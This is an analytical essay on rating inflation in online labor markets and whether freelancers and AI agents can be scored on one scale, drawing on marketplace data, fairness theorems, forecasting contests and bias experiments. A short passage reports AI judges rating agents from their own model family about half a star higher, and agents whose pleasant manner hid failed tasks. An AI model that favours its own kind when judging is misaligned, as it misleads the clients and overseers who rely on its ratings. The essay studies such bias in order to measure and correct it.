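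Markets for AI agents are too new to show long-run trends in ratings. The argument that agents' ratings and people's ratings inflate at different rates therefore relies on the history of people's ratings and on experiments in which people or AI models did the rating.

### How ratings rose in one labor market

*Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) studied a large online marketplace where employers rate freelancers after each job. The average rating rose from 3.74 out of 5 at the beginning of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and the share of jobs with a perfect score rose from 33% to 85%. Almost half of the rise in the average came in 2007. Over the whole period, a rating of 4.5 went from well above average to well below it. Ratings also rose in the four other marketplaces the paper examined, which included home rentals and local services.

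Ratings may have risen because better freelancers joined or because employers learned to choose them well. To distinguish these improvements from inflation, the researchers needed a second measure of satisfaction that employers had less reason to inflate.

A freelance marketplace began asking employers, in confidence, whether they would hire the freelancer again. About 15% answered "probably not" or "definitely not", yet fewer than 4% gave three stars or less in public. Of those who answered "definitely not", 28.4% publicly gave four or more stars. Employers who were happy in private almost never left a bad public rating. The marketplace later replaced this question with a private score from 0 to 10. Over nine months, the private scores fell while public ratings of the same jobs rose slightly.

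Written reviews provided a second measure covering the whole period. The researchers trained a model on early reviews to predict the number of stars from the text, then applied it to later reviews. If employers had only become happier, their written reviews should have improved as much as their star ratings. The average rating in this comparison rose from 3.96 to 4.86, but the model predicted an average of only 4.25 from the text of the later reviews. By this estimate, 0.61 of the 0.90-star increase, or about two-thirds, was inflation. Even employers who called the work "terrible" gave it an average of 2.4 stars in 2015, up from 1.4 in 2008.

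The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. An earlier version of the study, *Reputation in the Long-Run* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2017), attributed at least 35–45% of the rise to inflation. The abstract of the journal version, *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2022), attributes "much of" the rise to inflation and gives no percentage. The text method probably underestimates inflation, because praise in reviews can inflate too.

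### Why employers hold back

Filippas and colleagues explain inflation with a model in which a bad rating harms the freelancer and some of that harm also affects the employer, who may feel guilty or face a complaint from the freelancer. Employers also get some satisfaction from telling the truth. They hide a bad experience when that satisfaction is smaller than their share of the harm.

Suppose a successful job is worth $100 and a failed one is worth nothing. Half of freelancers succeed 80% of the time and the other half 20% of the time. Employers see only a freelancer's latest rating, good or bad, and pay what they expect the work to be worth. If everyone rates honestly, a freelancer can charge $68 after a good rating and $32 after a bad one, so a bad rating costs the freelancer $36. An employer who values honesty at $5 and feels a fifth of the freelancer's loss would suffer $7.20 worth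 of guilt from giving a bad rating, so they give a good one even after a failed job.

As more employers do the same, a good rating becomes weaker evidence of good work, so freelancers lose less by not having one. If nobody reported failures, the penalty for a bad rating would be only $18. A fifth of that is $3.60, so honest reporting would be worthwhile again. With these numbers, the market settles where employers report 56% of failures, because the penalty is then $25, a fifth of which is $5.

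In this version, inflation slows itself down, but a five-star scale also gives it a way to speed up. A four does little harm when many freelancers have threes and fours, but once almost everyone has a five, it marks a freelancer as one of the worst available. Employers who would once have given a four then give a five instead, which makes fours rarer and even more damaging.

In March 2015, the marketplace began publishing each freelancer's average private score, which let the researchers test whether employers care about harm to the freelancer. The marketplace updated the average only after five new ratings, so freelancers usually couldn't tell who had given them a low score. Private scores began rising immediately, but the tone of written reviews changed little. The scores rose by about 0.13 points on the ten-point scale relative to what the reviews predicted, and the gap kept widening.

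The researchers conclude that this happened because employers didn't want to damage a freelancer's prospects. They also mention that freelancers may have begun telling employers how much the once-private score now mattered. Fear of angering an individual freelancer is a poor explanation, since the batches hid who had given which score.

### If clients spare people but not software

Filippas and colleagues expect less inflation where ratings are less personal, as with products on Amazon or restaurants on Yelp. They cite research in which the average Amazon review became more negative over time. AI agents fall somewhere between a product and a person, because a client may exchange dozens of polite messages with one but knows that it doesn't need the income to live on.

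In the example, suppose clients feel guilt equal to a fifth of a freelancer's loss but only a twentieth of the loss to an agent's operator. Even when the operator faces the largest penalty, $36, clients feel only $1.80 worth of guilt, so they report every failure by an agent. If clients judge each group by its own ratings, they still report only 56% of freelancers' failures. Since half of all jobs fail, freelancers would receive good ratings on 72% of jobs and agents on 50%, even though their work is identical.

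The gap would also change over time. If the labor market had included AI agents from the start, and clients had kept rating them by the standards of the early reviews, an agent whose work matched the average freelancer's would have begun with about the same score. By 2016, the agent would have had a 4.25 and the freelancer a 4.86. A fixed threshold of 4.5 for large jobs would have had the same effect on both at first, but would later have excluded only the agent.

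Other forces could narrow this gap or reverse it. Clients may give five stars out of habit, whether a person or an agent did the work. *Designing Informative Rating Systems* (Garg and Johari, 2019) describes a 2018 trial on the same labor market that added a question with a scale from 0 to 5. Although the question was new, 80.6% of the answers were fives. An agent that joins an inflated marketplace may therefore get inflated ratings from its first day. *Inflation in Reputation Systems?* reports that reviewers who are new to a platform's community are less likely to inflate, which also suggests that people partly learn the habit from others.

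The date of joining also affects lifetime scores. A freelancer who did half their jobs at 2007's average rating and half at 2016's would have a lifetime score of about 4.3, while an agent that joined in 2016 and did average work would have 4.85. The marketplace limited this problem by giving more prominence to the score from the last six months. In a network without such a rule, agents that restart their record with each new model would have an advantage over people with long careers, because all of the agents' ratings would be recent.

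Low prices can also raise an agent's ratings. *Harvesting Ratings* models a market in which consumers rate value for money, and later customers can't tell whether a good rating came from quality or from a discount. A weak newcomer can therefore charge little at first to collect good ratings. If an agent cleans a spreadsheet for $5 and a freelancer charges $100, the client may take a star off the freelancer's rating for a wrong column but forgive the agent for the same mistake.

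Operators can also influence how much sympathy clients feel. A one-person company could put its owner's photograph on the agent's profile and mention that bad reviews threaten the business. Clients might then avoid giving the agent a bad rating for the owner's sake.

### How people judge mistakes by machines

The ideal test would show raters identical work, tell half of them that a person did it and half that an AI agent did, and compare the ratings. There is little evidence of this kind, particularly for paid jobs where the rating affects someone's income.

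The closest research is on advice. *Human aversion?* (Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha, 2025) reviews studies of "algorithm aversion", people's reluctance to rely on algorithms. In the best-known work, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people lose more confidence in an algorithm than in a person after the same mistake. Other studies in the review found that reliance varies with the situation, and that people are more willing to trust AI when little is at stake. These studies mostly measure whose advice people follow, and a client who loses confidence in an agent after one error could still give it five stars.

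*GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026), a study by Amazon researchers, also had people rate AI agents, but without comparing them with human workers. A panel of three read 150 customer-service conversations handled by AI agents and gave only 40 of them a satisfaction rating of 5 or more out of 7, so its ratings were not generous overall. But the agents had failed the customer's task in 23 of those 40 conversations (57.5%). That is almost exactly the failure rate in the whole sample, so a high satisfaction rating did not indicate whether the agent had done the job.

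The panel members were outsiders who had nothing to lose if a refund went missing, and many of the tasks were hard, so their ratings can't be compared with the 85% of freelance jobs that got five stars. The panel's ratings do suggest that an agent's pleasant manner can hide a failure. Harsh judgment of visible mistakes would lower agents' scores, while failures that clients never notice would raise them. The net effect could depend on the task, because a wrong total in a spreadsheet is easier to spot than an invented source in a research report.

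### When the rater is an AI agent

AI agents that rate others might be lenient too, but perhaps for different reasons.

Rilke and Sliwka (2026), in *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5 mini to rate the chief executives of the S&P 500 companies. Even when they told it to give the lowest mark to the worst 20%, it gave that mark to only 0.2%. When it rated five executives at once, the figure rose only to 0.8%. The researchers suspect the model learned this leniency from human writing, in which people seldom describe leaders as failures.

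The leniency disappeared when the model had objective evidence. In an earlier experiment by Kusterer and Sliwka, workers typed text from ten pages of blurred images. Human raters saw a worker's result on one random page and the average for all workers, then estimated the worker's overall score from 0 to 100. Some raters knew that each extra point would earn the worker two more cents. Given the same evidence, they rated workers 9.7 points higher than the others did, a difference worth about 19 cents to the worker.

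Rilke and Sliwka gave GPT-5 mini the same information. Telling it about the bonus changed its ratings by less than a tenth of a point. Its ratings were also closer to the workers' true scores than the human ratings were, by about 9 points without the bonus and 13 with it. If clients' sympathy drives inflation, ratings should inflate less on a network where AI agents do most of the rating, provided the agents can see objective results. People would then lose the benefit of that sympathy, and a freelancer who works mainly for human clients would have a higher score than an equally good one who works for AI agents.

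AI raters also have biases. In *GAUGE*, AI models judged about 3,700 conversations by agents built on models from six companies. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 rated agents built on Claude models 0.75 points higher on the seven-point scale than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did, after adjusting for how differently the two judges rated other agents. That is about half a star on a five-star scale. Bodhwani and colleagues interpret this as a judge favoring its own model family, but the comparison alone can't rule out that GPT-5.5 rated Claude agents too low.

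Half a star is a large difference in a market where most participants are rated above 4.5. Freelancers can benefit from favoritism within a model family only if they use a model from that family for their work. A freelancer competing with a Claude agent for jobs posted by other Claude agents could be at a disadvantage for reasons unrelated to the work.

GPT-5.5 was also about 0.8 points stricter than Claude Opus 4.8. If many clients switched their agents from one model to the other, everyone's new ratings would shift within days, and the average would rise or fall suddenly instead of drifting slowly as it would with human raters. Both models ranked the agents well overall. But when two agents' success rates were within ten percentage points of each other, Claude Opus 4.8 ranked the worse one higher 31% of the time. Well-rated workers who bid for the same job often have success rates that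 close.

It is less clear whether AI agents are biased against people as such. Feng and colleagues had a GPT-4 agent combine two predictions, with labels identifying the source of each as a person or a machine-learning model. The agent gave human-labeled predictions 1.2 to 1.5 percentage points less weight than unlabeled ones, but gave machine-labeled predictions about the same weight as unlabeled ones. When both sources made large errors, the agent's reported trust in them did not differ significantly, so an operator who asked it whether it trusted people less would have missed the bias.

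The paper also concludes that the agent punished human errors more severely than machine errors, but its figures for sources with large errors don't support this. Each additional point of past error lowered the human source's weight by 0.29 points and the machine source's by 0.30. The remaining bias is small, comes from an old model, and concerns advice, so it is weak evidence that AI clients would underrate freelancers.

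### Remedies that could suit both groups

Ratings inflated in the labor market that Filippas and colleagues studied, despite two measures meant to make honesty easier. The marketplace revealed both parties' ratings at the same time, so that neither could retaliate, and published private scores in anonymous batches. Keeping feedback entirely private preserves candor, but then strangers can't use it to choose a worker.

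Changing the wording of the scale has worked better, at least for a few months. In the 2018 trial, Garg and Johari randomly assigned clients to different versions of an extra question about the freelancer. Some versions used words instead of numbers and offered more positive answers than negative ones, so clients could be kind without choosing the top answer. More than 66,000 clients submitted feedback over 90 days.

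| Question | Lowest answer | Highest answer | Average answer (0 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall rating, in numbers | 0 | 5 | 4.59 |
| Overall rating, in adjectives | Terrible | Best possible freelancer! | 3.65 |
| Comparison with others the client has hired | Worst Freelancer I've Hired | Best Freelancer I've Hired | 3.76 |
| Comparison with the client's expectations | Much worse than I expected | Beyond what I could have expected | 3.34 |

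Clients chose the top answer no more than 35.8% of the time in any verbal version. The verbal answers were also more informative. Clients who chose "Best Freelancer I've Hired" later rehired the freelancer at 1.56 times the average rate, compared with 1.18 times for clients who gave a numerical five.

One group of clients also read that their answer would not affect the freelancer's score. Their average was 3.78, almost the same as the 3.76 without the note. This fits poorly with the theory that guilt drives inflation, since clients should have been harsher when their answer couldn't hurt the freelancer. Perhaps a scale on which "above average" is a middling answer already lets them be honest without feeling cruel. The scale's wording made far more difference than the note.

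The average answers did not visibly inflate over the 90 days. But among clients who gave at least ten ratings, they rose at a rate that could add a full point after 100 ratings. A company that hires for many small jobs could give that many within weeks. Filippas and colleagues doubt that adding levels to a scale can do more than delay inflation, and 90 days is too short to show otherwise.

The trial covered only freelancers, and two of its three verbal scales would be risky in a mixed network. A client who has hired forty agents and two freelancers would compare a new agent mostly with other agents. A client who expects software to be flawless would mark an agent down for a mistake they would expect from a person. The third scale, which uses adjectives, avoids an explicit comparison, but "great" can still mean great for a machine. Answers that describe the result, such as "I used it as delivered",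 "I had to make small corrections" and "I had to redo it", should be easier to compare between people and agents. Nobody has yet tested whether such a scale resists inflation.

Objective checks would help both human and AI raters. For the spreadsheet job, the marketplace could count the errors in a random sample of rows and show the result before asking for a rating, as in the typing experiment, where raters saw one page in ten. In *GAUGE*, AI judges that saw only the conversation did little better than chance at telling success from failure. When a judge could also see the customer's goal and the agent's actions, 20% of the conversations it approved were failures, compared with 40.2% of all conversations.

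The network could correct for different rates of inflation statistically. If agents averaged 4.25 stars and freelancers 4.85, for example, it could add 0.6 to every agent's score. That would be right only if both groups did equally good work, and it would hide any real difference between them. If 85% of freelancers' jobs earn a perfect score, no adjustment can show which of those jobs were excellent and which merely acceptable. Adjusting for how strictly each AI model rates can also be unreliable. Bodhwani and colleagues tried to recalibrate their AI judges, and the improvement vanished on data they hadn't used to fit the correction.

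A network can look for unequal leniency in records it already has. Each month, it can compare the star ratings that freelancers and agents receive with common review phrases, such as "would not hire again". If that phrase comes with an average of 2.4 stars for people and 1.4 for agents, clients are probably rating people more leniently. To rule out other explanations, the network could ask volunteers to rate finished work randomly labeled "human" or "AI", and tell them afterwards that the labels were random.

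Marketplaces may not want to remove rating inflation entirely. *The Consequences of Rating Inflation on Platforms* studied a platform that changed how it displayed ratings in one neighborhood. The change raised ratings there, and purchases and sellers' sales increased. A platform that earns a commission on each sale would lose some income by reducing inflation, whether in ratings of people or of agents.

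## Does an equal score predict equal reliability in a person and an agent?

Suppose a marketplace has corrected for lenient clients, so that freelancers and AI agents get equal ratings for equally good work. A freelancer and an agent who both score 96% could still have different chances of getting the next job right.

A score is comparable across two groups if the same value predicts the same outcome on the same task in both. If freelancers with a score of 96% complete 96% of spreadsheet jobs as agreed, agents with a score of 96% should too. Statisticians call this calibration within groups.

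People's and agents' scores may not be comparable if the two groups earned them on different tasks, if their failures do different amounts of harm, or if one group has more reliable members. The scores are also not comparable when the numbers used to calculate them are in different units.

### An average that measures nothing

Raters in the ERC-8004 registry choose their own labels for what a number measures. Xiong and colleagues found labels that follow quite different conventions:

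| Label | Blockchain | Ratings | Average | What the numbers appear to be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| personality | BNB Smart Chain | 5,309 | 77.8 | Marks out of 100 |
| health-check | Ethereum | 13 | 3.8 | Marks out of 5 |
| miner-vouch | Base | 957 | 1 | Yes or no (always yes) |
| trade | Base | 2,946 | 0 | Yes or no (always no) |
| revenues | Base | 732 | 1,639.9 | Dollars |

Suppose one agent has a health check of 4 out of 5, a personality rating of 88 out of 100, a 1 for being reachable, and revenue of $1,640. The plain average of these numbers is 433, which doesn't measure anything. Another agent has perfect marks on the first three but only $820 in revenue, so its average is 232. The first agent ranks far higher despite its worse ratings because it earned more money.

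Averaging only the ratings that share a label doesn't solve the problem. Half of the "review" ratings on Ethereum were 4 or less, while a quarter were 86 or more, so some reviewers were apparently marking out of 5 and others out of 100. Limiting all ratings to a range of 0 to 100 wouldn't be enough either, because the $1,640 would become a perfect 100 and a perfect health check would still be a 5. Xiong and colleagues recommend that the registry fix a unit, a range and a direction for each label, and average ratings only within a label. The direction matters because a high number is good for revenue but bad for response time.

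Many registered agents also offer no service whose reliability a score could predict. Only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file that listed at least one service.

A mixed network could make the same mistake less obviously by converting freelancers' stars and agents' uptime to percentages. A 4.8-star freelancer would get 96%, and an agent whose server is nearly always running would get 99%. Both numbers are on a scale of 0 to 100, but the agent's doesn't measure the quality of its work.

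### Different tasks and different failures

Even with a common unit, a score can reflect a different kind of work from the job at hand. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a client who needs a security audit of a financial program that handles $10 million. One agent has completed 500 debugging jobs with a 92% success rate, according to automated tests. Another has done 50 debugging jobs with an 88% success rate and 30 security audits with an 85% success rate, according to expert reviewers. The second agent's overall rate is about 87%, so a single score would favor the first, which has only done debugging.

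Chishti and colleagues would keep a separate record for each type of work and give more weight to evidence from rigorous checks. Each record would then cover fewer jobs, which increases uncertainty. By Prost's measure, the uncertainty about the second agent is 0.024 over all 80 jobs, but 0.063 over the 30 audits.

Failures can also differ in cost when the task is the same. Suppose a freelancer and an agent each complete 96 out of 100 spreadsheet jobs as agreed. The freelancer delivers the other four late, which costs clients $50 each time. The agent misformats three, at a cost of $10 each, and in the fourth it overwrites the client's customer records, which costs $5,000 to fix. Both score 96%, but the average loss is $2 a job with the freelancer and about $50 with the agent.

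A network could show the average loss beside the success rate, but rare failures take a long time to appear in a job history. If the agent destroys records in one job out of 100, it has a 60% chance of completing its first 50 jobs without doing so. A client would need to see about 300 jobs to have a 95% chance of finding the problem.

### The same record, different odds

Until a record is very long, a good prediction also depends on how common reliable workers are in the group. Suppose a reliable worker has a 90% chance of finishing a trial batch of jobs without a complaint, and an unreliable one has a 30% chance. Suppose also that 90% of people on the network are reliable but only 60% of agents are. These shares are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. The probability that a person with one clean batch is reliable is

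(0.9 × 0.9) / (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3),

or 96%. For an agent with the same record it is 82%.

More evidence narrows the gap. After three clean batches, the probability is 99.6% for a person and 97.6% for an agent, provided the results are independent, which they may not be for copies of one agent. For newcomers, though, the network can't give equal records equal scores and also have equal scores predict equal reliability. If it chooses equal reliability, an agent gets a lower score than a person with an identical record, and the agent's operator can fairly object to a score lowered by other agents' failures.

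### Equal meaning or equal error rates

A similar conflict arose in the American courts over COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been labeled high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that defendants labeled high-risk were equally likely to reoffend whatever their race. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that the equality Northpointe cited made the kind of imbalance ProPublica found unavoidable, because 51% of the Black defendants in the data reoffended, compared with 39% of the white ones.

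Her argument applies to any label and any two groups. Suppose a network has 1,000 people, 900 of them reliable, and 1,000 agents, 600 of them reliable. The network gives some members a "trusted" badge. In each group, 80% of the reliable members get the badge, and 95% of the members with the badge are reliable.

This means 720 reliable people have badges. They make up 95% of the people with badges, so about 38 unreliable people must have badges too. That means 38% of the 100 unreliable people passed. Among the agents, 480 reliable ones and about 25 unreliable ones have badges, so only 6% of the 400 unreliable agents passed.

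Chouldechova put this relationship into a formula. Let *p* be the share of a group that is reliable, *m* the share of badge holders who are reliable, and *t* the share of reliable members who get a badge. The share of unreliable members who get one is then

(*p* / (1 − *p*)) × ((1 − *m*) / *m*) × *t*.

If *m* and *t* are the same in both groups but *p* is not, the result must differ. If the network limited the pass rate for unreliable people to 6%, the same as for unreliable agents, and kept the badge 95% accurate, then by the formula it could give badges to only 120 of the 900 reliable people.

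Suppose the network makes the error rates equal instead, so that in both groups 80% of reliable members and 10% of unreliable ones get a badge.

| What the network equalizes | Group | Reliable members with a badge | Unreliable members with a badge | Share of unreliable members who pass | Share of badge holders who are reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of the badge | People | 720 | 38 | 38% | 95% |
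| Meaning of the badge | AI agents | 480 | 25 | 6% | 95% |
| Error rates | People | 720 | 10 | 10% | 98.6% |
| Error rates | AI agents | 480 | 40 | 10% | 92.3% |

Even with equal error rates, a person with the badge is more likely to be reliable than an agent with it. For example, a client might gain $100 from a good job and lose $1,900 from a bad one. If reliable members always succeed and unreliable ones always fail, this client gains $73 on average by hiring a person with the badge but loses $54 on average by hiring an agent with it.

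Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a parallel result for scores that express a probability. They considered three conditions:

- The score is calibrated within each group.
- Reliable members have the same average score in both groups.
- Unreliable members have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if the groups have equal shares of reliable members, or if the score predicts perfectly. The example shows why. Let *x* be the average score of reliable members and *y* that of unreliable ones. In a calibrated system, a group's average score equals its share of reliable members, so

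0.9*x* + 0.1*y* = 0.9 for people, and

0.6*x* + 0.4*y* = 0.6 for agents.

The equation for people gives *y* = 9(1 − *x*), and the one for agents gives *y* = 1.5(1 − *x*). Both can be true only if *x* is 1 and *y* is 0, so every reliable member must score 100% and every unreliable one zero. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if it is nearly perfect or the groups' shares are nearly equal.

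A network can work toward both exceptions. Better evidence brings the score closer to perfect prediction, and stricter entry tests for agents could raise the share of reliable agents toward the share among people.

### What buyers need and what rated members can ask for

Buyers need scores to be calibrated, so that agents and people with the same score fail equally often. If agents with a score of 95% failed more often than people with that score, buyers who noticed would start trusting agents' scores less. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that they would have a clear incentive to do so.

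The people and operators being rated have more reason to care about error rates. A reliable agent's operator can ask that the agent be as likely to get a badge as a reliable person. Sometimes this demand and the buyer's can both be met. When the network made the badge mean the same thing for people and agents, 80% of reliable members in each group got one, and only unreliable members' chances of getting one differed between the groups.

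Even that compromise can be wasteful. In *On Fairness and Calibration*, Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) showed that calibration is compatible with equalizing only one type of error, and that no method of doing so is better than randomizing some of an existing method's predictions. In the example, if a test passes 80% of reliable people and 10% of unreliable ones, 98.6% of the people who get a badge are reliable. To lower that to 95%, the network would have to give badges to another 28 unreliable people, who would be the only ones to benefit.

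A better option is to keep the test unchanged and show the probability, 98.6% for the people who pass and 92.3% for the agents. Clients could then apply their own thresholds, but a common cutoff would still produce unequal errors. In a simulation with a calibrated score, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) found that at every common cutoff, the group with more positive cases had more false positives and fewer false negatives. On a marketplace, unreliable people would pass more often than unreliable agents, and reliable agents would be rejected more often than reliable people. Separate cutoffs can equalize the errors, but clients could then no longer assume that everyone who passed had met the same minimum probability.

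This arrangement would disadvantage reliable agents, because they would get a lower score than reliable people with the same record. Their operators can reasonably demand a way to distinguish them from unreliable agents, such as naming a verified principal, putting down a stake or taking a supervised test. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, once the evidence includes everything that predicts a member's conduct, knowing the member's group doesn't improve the prediction. A network that collected enough of this evidence could stop using the categories "person" and "agent" to calculate scores.

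Which errors matter most is an ethical question, as Chouldechova says of fairness in general. A wrong high-risk label can keep someone in jail longer. A reliable freelancer who is refused a badge may lose most of their income, while the operator of a reliable agent would lose some sales.

### Forecasting contests

A shared scale is easiest to justify for work whose results anyone can check, such as forecasting. A forecaster gives the probability that an event will happen. One standard measure, the Brier score, squares the difference between that probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% for an event that happens scores (1 − 0.8)², or 0.04, whether a person or an AI model made it and however sympathetic the client is.

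Metaculus, a forecasting platform, gives professional forecasters and AI systems some of the same questions and hides the professionals' answers from the AI systems. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots finished 20 points per question behind the professionals. In spring 2026, a team of the ten best bots and a team of ten professionals answered 99 shared questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver that quarter. The bots finished 1.25 points per question behind, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the summer they were only 0.26 points behind (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Agents as a group can therefore change faster than a network updates its estimates of them. Anyone who still discounted AI forecasts by 20 points in 2026 would have been badly wrong.

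The professionals and the bots had equal averages on identical questions, but their patterns of errors differed. The professionals did better on 64% of the spring questions, but when the bots won, they often won by more. A buyer who wants the better answer most of the time would have chosen the professionals, even though the total scores gave little reason to prefer either group. The result also depended on the mix of questions. The bots were 2.51 points behind on yes-or-no questions and 5.02 behind on multiple-choice ones, but 3.47 ahead on numerical ones. Metaculus warns that these samples are small.

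People and bots can also compete as individuals on a single leaderboard. De Neufville (2026), who works with a company that builds AI forecasters, reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that in August bots held five of the top ten places in the Summer Metaculus Cup, including first.

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares people and AI systems less directly. In July 2026, the Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptionally accurate records. A system from the company Cassi AI ranked above them on questions taken from prediction markets and similar platforms. But the superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that they worked largely alone and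 updated their forecasts little, whereas superforecasters normally discuss and revise them. Good Judgment has an interest in the outcome because it sells superforecasters' services, but the Institute acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable as the human forecasts age.

The published numbers can mislead even when the arithmetic is correct. A leaderboard from April 20, reproduced in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), gave the superforecasters 80.3 on market questions. By August their score was 75.6, although they had made no new forecasts. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, traced the fall to the way ForecastBench calculates its index. It compares each forecaster's squared error with the market's on the same questions. The superforecasters averaged 0.0830 and the market 0.1003, a difference of −0.0173 that never changed. ForecastBench then converts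 the difference into an index:

100 × (1 − √(*C* − 0.0173)),

where *C* is the market's average error over all the questions in the pool. *C* had risen by 37% in four months, to 0.0769, as harder questions entered the pool. Cassi's best system stood at 76.6 in August. Someone who compared that with the superforecasters' April score would have put the people almost four points ahead, when on the same day they were one point behind.

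Forecasters on ForecastBench also see a recent market price for each market question. By Dominus's calculation, repeating that price would score about 70.9, and 442 of the 527 entries did significantly worse than the price. ForecastBench's own baseline models typically scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, which is barely better than answering 50% every time. A client who relied on the 68.1 for a question that no market covers would badly overestimate how well the model forecasts.

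People and AI can therefore be scored on the same scale when outcomes can be checked, but the score predicts reliability only on similar questions with similar information. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI now equals or beats the best people on traditional forecasting questions. It is still unclear how far this success extends to other kinds of questions, such as what would happen to the stock market if a particular party won an election.

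### Chess ratings and the need for shared games

Chess also has results that nobody needs to rate, but a chess rating means something only in relation to other players' ratings. In the Elo system, a player's expected share of the points against an opponent is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)),

where *D* is the player's rating minus the opponent's. A player rated 200 points higher can expect about 76%.

Chess ratings predict results only through the difference between two players' ratings. If someone added 300 points to every chess program's rating, the predictions for games between programs would stay the same. So if people played only people and programs played only programs, a person's 2,500 and a program's 2,500 would not be comparable, even though both came from the same formula.

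Games between the pools make it possible to compare their ratings. If programs score 76% against people with the same nominal rating, adding 200 points to every program's rating puts the two lists on the same scale. Estimating this correction accurately takes many games. With 100 games and no draws, a 76% score is consistent with a correction of about 130 to 290 points. A single correction also works only if the programs' advantage is about the same at every rating level.

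ForecastBench links its pools less directly. The superforecasters had 57 resolved market questions from one round, while AI systems answered up to 3,076 from other rounds, so both are compared with the market price. This works only if the market is equally hard to beat on both sets of questions. Dominus found that forecasters generally do better against the market when it is uncertain, but that correcting for the superforecasters' mix of questions would change their result only from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

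When freelancers and agents do different jobs for different clients, their scores are like ratings from separate chess pools, which can't be compared directly. To compare them, a marketplace could take freelancers and agents with scores near 96%, randomly assign them jobs from the same set, and have the results checked by people who don't know who did the work. If the freelancers really succeed 96% of the time and the agents 92%, the test would need about 550 jobs from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At $100 a job, paying the freelancers alone would cost $55,000, but the marketplace could save most of that by using real clients' jobs with results that are easy to check. It would also have to repeat the agents' half of the test whenever operators made a major change to their agents' models.

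## What is lost if people and AI agents are rated separately?

A marketplace could avoid the expense of testing freelancers and agents on the same jobs by giving each group its own list and its own score. Nobody would then see a freelancer's 96% next to an agent's 96% and assume they mean the same thing. The strongest case for keeping one scale instead has four premises:

- Clients need to compare every offer, whoever makes it.
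- Equal conduct deserves equal credit.
- A separate scale for agents would entrench prejudice against them.
- Separate scales need a reliable way to tell people from agents, and networks don't have one.

The premise about distinguishing people from agents is the strongest. The others are partly true, but they support only a common unit and common rules of judgment, and a network can have both without a single score.

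### Comparing every offer

The client with a spreadsheet to clean can hire only one bidder. If the marketplace shows 4.8 stars for the freelancer and a silver badge for the agent, the client has to guess how the two ratings compare, and may pick whichever kind of worker they have used before. The better bidder can then lose the job without anyone noticing.

A client needs to know how likely each bidder is to do the job as agreed. A marketplace can estimate this from separate records for people and AI agents, correct each for its raters' leniency, and show both results as percentages.

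Treating people and AI agents alike by hiding which is which can lead people to make worse choices. Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues tested this in three experiments with 975 people (*Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners*, 2025). In each round, a selector had 10 points and could keep them or entrust them to one of two candidates. The chosen candidate received 30 points and decided how many to give back. Selectors could first ask both candidates a question. In the mixed groups, five of the ten candidates were bots running on GPT-4o. Players were anonymous and the pairings changed every round, so no candidate could build a personal record.

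In the first experiment, selectors didn't know which candidates were bots. The bots returned 19.1 points on average and the people 11.4, but selectors expected about 13 or 14 from either. They had attributed the bots' generosity to people and the people's selfishness to bots. They made the most profitable choice 57% of the time, compared with 68% in groups without bots. The bots' replies were more than twice as long as the people's, and always picking the longer reply would have found the most profitable candidate in about 76% of rounds.

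Individual scores would have cleared up much of this confusion, since selectors could have checked what each candidate had returned before. The result applies mainly to newcomers. When a bidder has no record, knowing whether it is a person or an agent may be the most useful information a client has.

### Equal credit for equal conduct

If a freelancer and an agent both deliver a clean spreadsheet on time, it seems wrong to give the agent fewer stars. Experiments suggest that people treat machines worse than they treat other people, even when the machines' conduct can't explain the difference.

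In *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners* (Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2025), nearly 2,000 people played a game in groups of four. In each of 20 rounds, players chose how many tokens to put into a common pool, which the researchers multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. Players got back only 0.4 tokens for each token they gave, so each player did best by giving nothing, although the group did best if everyone gave everything. All the players were human, but the researchers told some of them that their three partners were machines.

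| What players could do after each round | Participants | How much less players gave if they thought their partners were machines (tokens, 95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| See the group's total | 684 | 2.4 to 4.0 |
| See what each player gave | 328 | 1.5 to 5.8 |
| See this and pay to reward others | 328 | 2.2 to 5.9 |
| See this and pay to punish others | 324 | 1.0 to 4.2 |
| See this and pay to do either | 324 | −1.5 to 2.3 |

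A reward is the closest thing in this game to a good rating. When players could reward but not punish, they gave a reward at 73% of opportunities if they thought their partners were human and at 47% if they thought their partners were machines. Players who believed they were playing with machines also contributed less, which may explain some of the difference.

Only the combination of rewards and punishments closed the gap. After seeing the data, Makovi and colleagues offered a tentative explanation. Players who thought they were dealing with machines tended to cut their contributions after collecting two or three rewards, as if testing how little they could get away with. They stopped doing so when their partners could also punish them, even though actual punishments were rare. If the same holds in a mixed network, agents should be able to complain about clients as well as praise them, with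 safeguards against false complaints.

The researchers also told some players that only one or two of their partners were machines. These players contributed as much as those who thought all their partners were human. The bias may therefore be smaller than the table suggests in a network that includes many people.

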